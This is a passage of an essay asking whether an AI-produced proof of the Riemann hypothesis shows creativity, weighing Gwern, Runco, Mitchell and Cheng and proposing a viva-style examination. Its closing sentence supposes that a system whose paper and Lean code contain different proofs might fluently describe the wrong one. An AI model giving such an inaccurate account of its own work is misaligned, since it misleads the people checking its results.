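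Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it worked completely differently. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that it may be mathematics' "Move 37". Nobody can confirm either judgement yet because, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out, no human fully understands the proof. Its obscurity would also help it pass the Lovelace test. This is another reason to distrust that test, because a long, badly explained proof should not get more credit for originality than a clear one.

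The usual reply to the sceptics is that people recombine old material too, as Hume argued. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern proposes a mechanism in which a resting brain repeatedly picks two stored facts at random, considers them together, and brings the result to consciousness only if it is interesting. Someone with 10,000 facts has almost 50 million pairs to try. Nearly all are useless, so most of the skill lies in judging which results to keep. Those results are stored too, and can be combined with everything else.

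Gwern offered this guess to explain why language models had not yet made a real breakthrough. He suggested that they lacked such a background process and could not learn from experience. The results of 2026 count against the idea that a model needs to daydream to discover anything, at least in mathematics. They fit his emphasis on the critic better, because a mathematician or a program can reject a bad proof more easily than most other bad ideas. Budd and Scarfe object that AI systems depend on people to supply this kind of constraint from outside. Lean is such a constraint, but Mowshowitz reports that the released summaries of the model's reasoning show it spending much of its effort checking its own work, so not all of the criticism came from outside.

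### Evidence of originality and evidence of mind

Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put into Claude, so the proof was not a stored response. Blind search could not have produced it either, because even if each of its 17 million lines had offered only two choices, there would have been about 10^5,100,000 possible proofs. The program that builds an endgame tablebase also finds moves that nobody had thought of, but it can examine every position. Whatever found the Riemann proof had to choose promising steps and ignore nearly all the others.

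This is good evidence of mathematical skill. Descartes would have answered that a clock is also better than people at its one task. The psychologist Mark Runco, whom Budd and Scarfe discuss, argues that creativity requires more than a new and useful product. The creator must also have intent and authenticity, which means acting from its own beliefs and motives. He calls what machines produce "pseudo-creativity", partly because machines don't find their own problems.

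Budd and Scarfe doubt that intelligent reasoning has to resemble human creativity so closely, since a jet flies without flapping its wings. There is also some evidence against the premise about problems. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had itself posed a few of the questions in the company's collection. They told Scientific American that these questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that in August 2026 Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found another result about the zeta function while trying. Claude volunteered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. If the report is accurate, Claude recognised something worth keeping in a failed attempt.

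Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, wrote in 2019 that being creative requires the ability to understand and judge what one has created. An examiner could test for this with the method Turing borrowed from the *viva voce*, asking the system which step of its proof would fail if one assumption were weakened, whether a simpler argument would work, and which of its 372 families of results matters most. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the Riemann proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, an achievement in engineering rather than mountaineering. Good answers would weaken her comparison, because a helicopter can't describe the route. But the examiner would have to check them against the proof itself, since a system whose paper and Lean code contain different proofs might fluently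 describe the wrong one.
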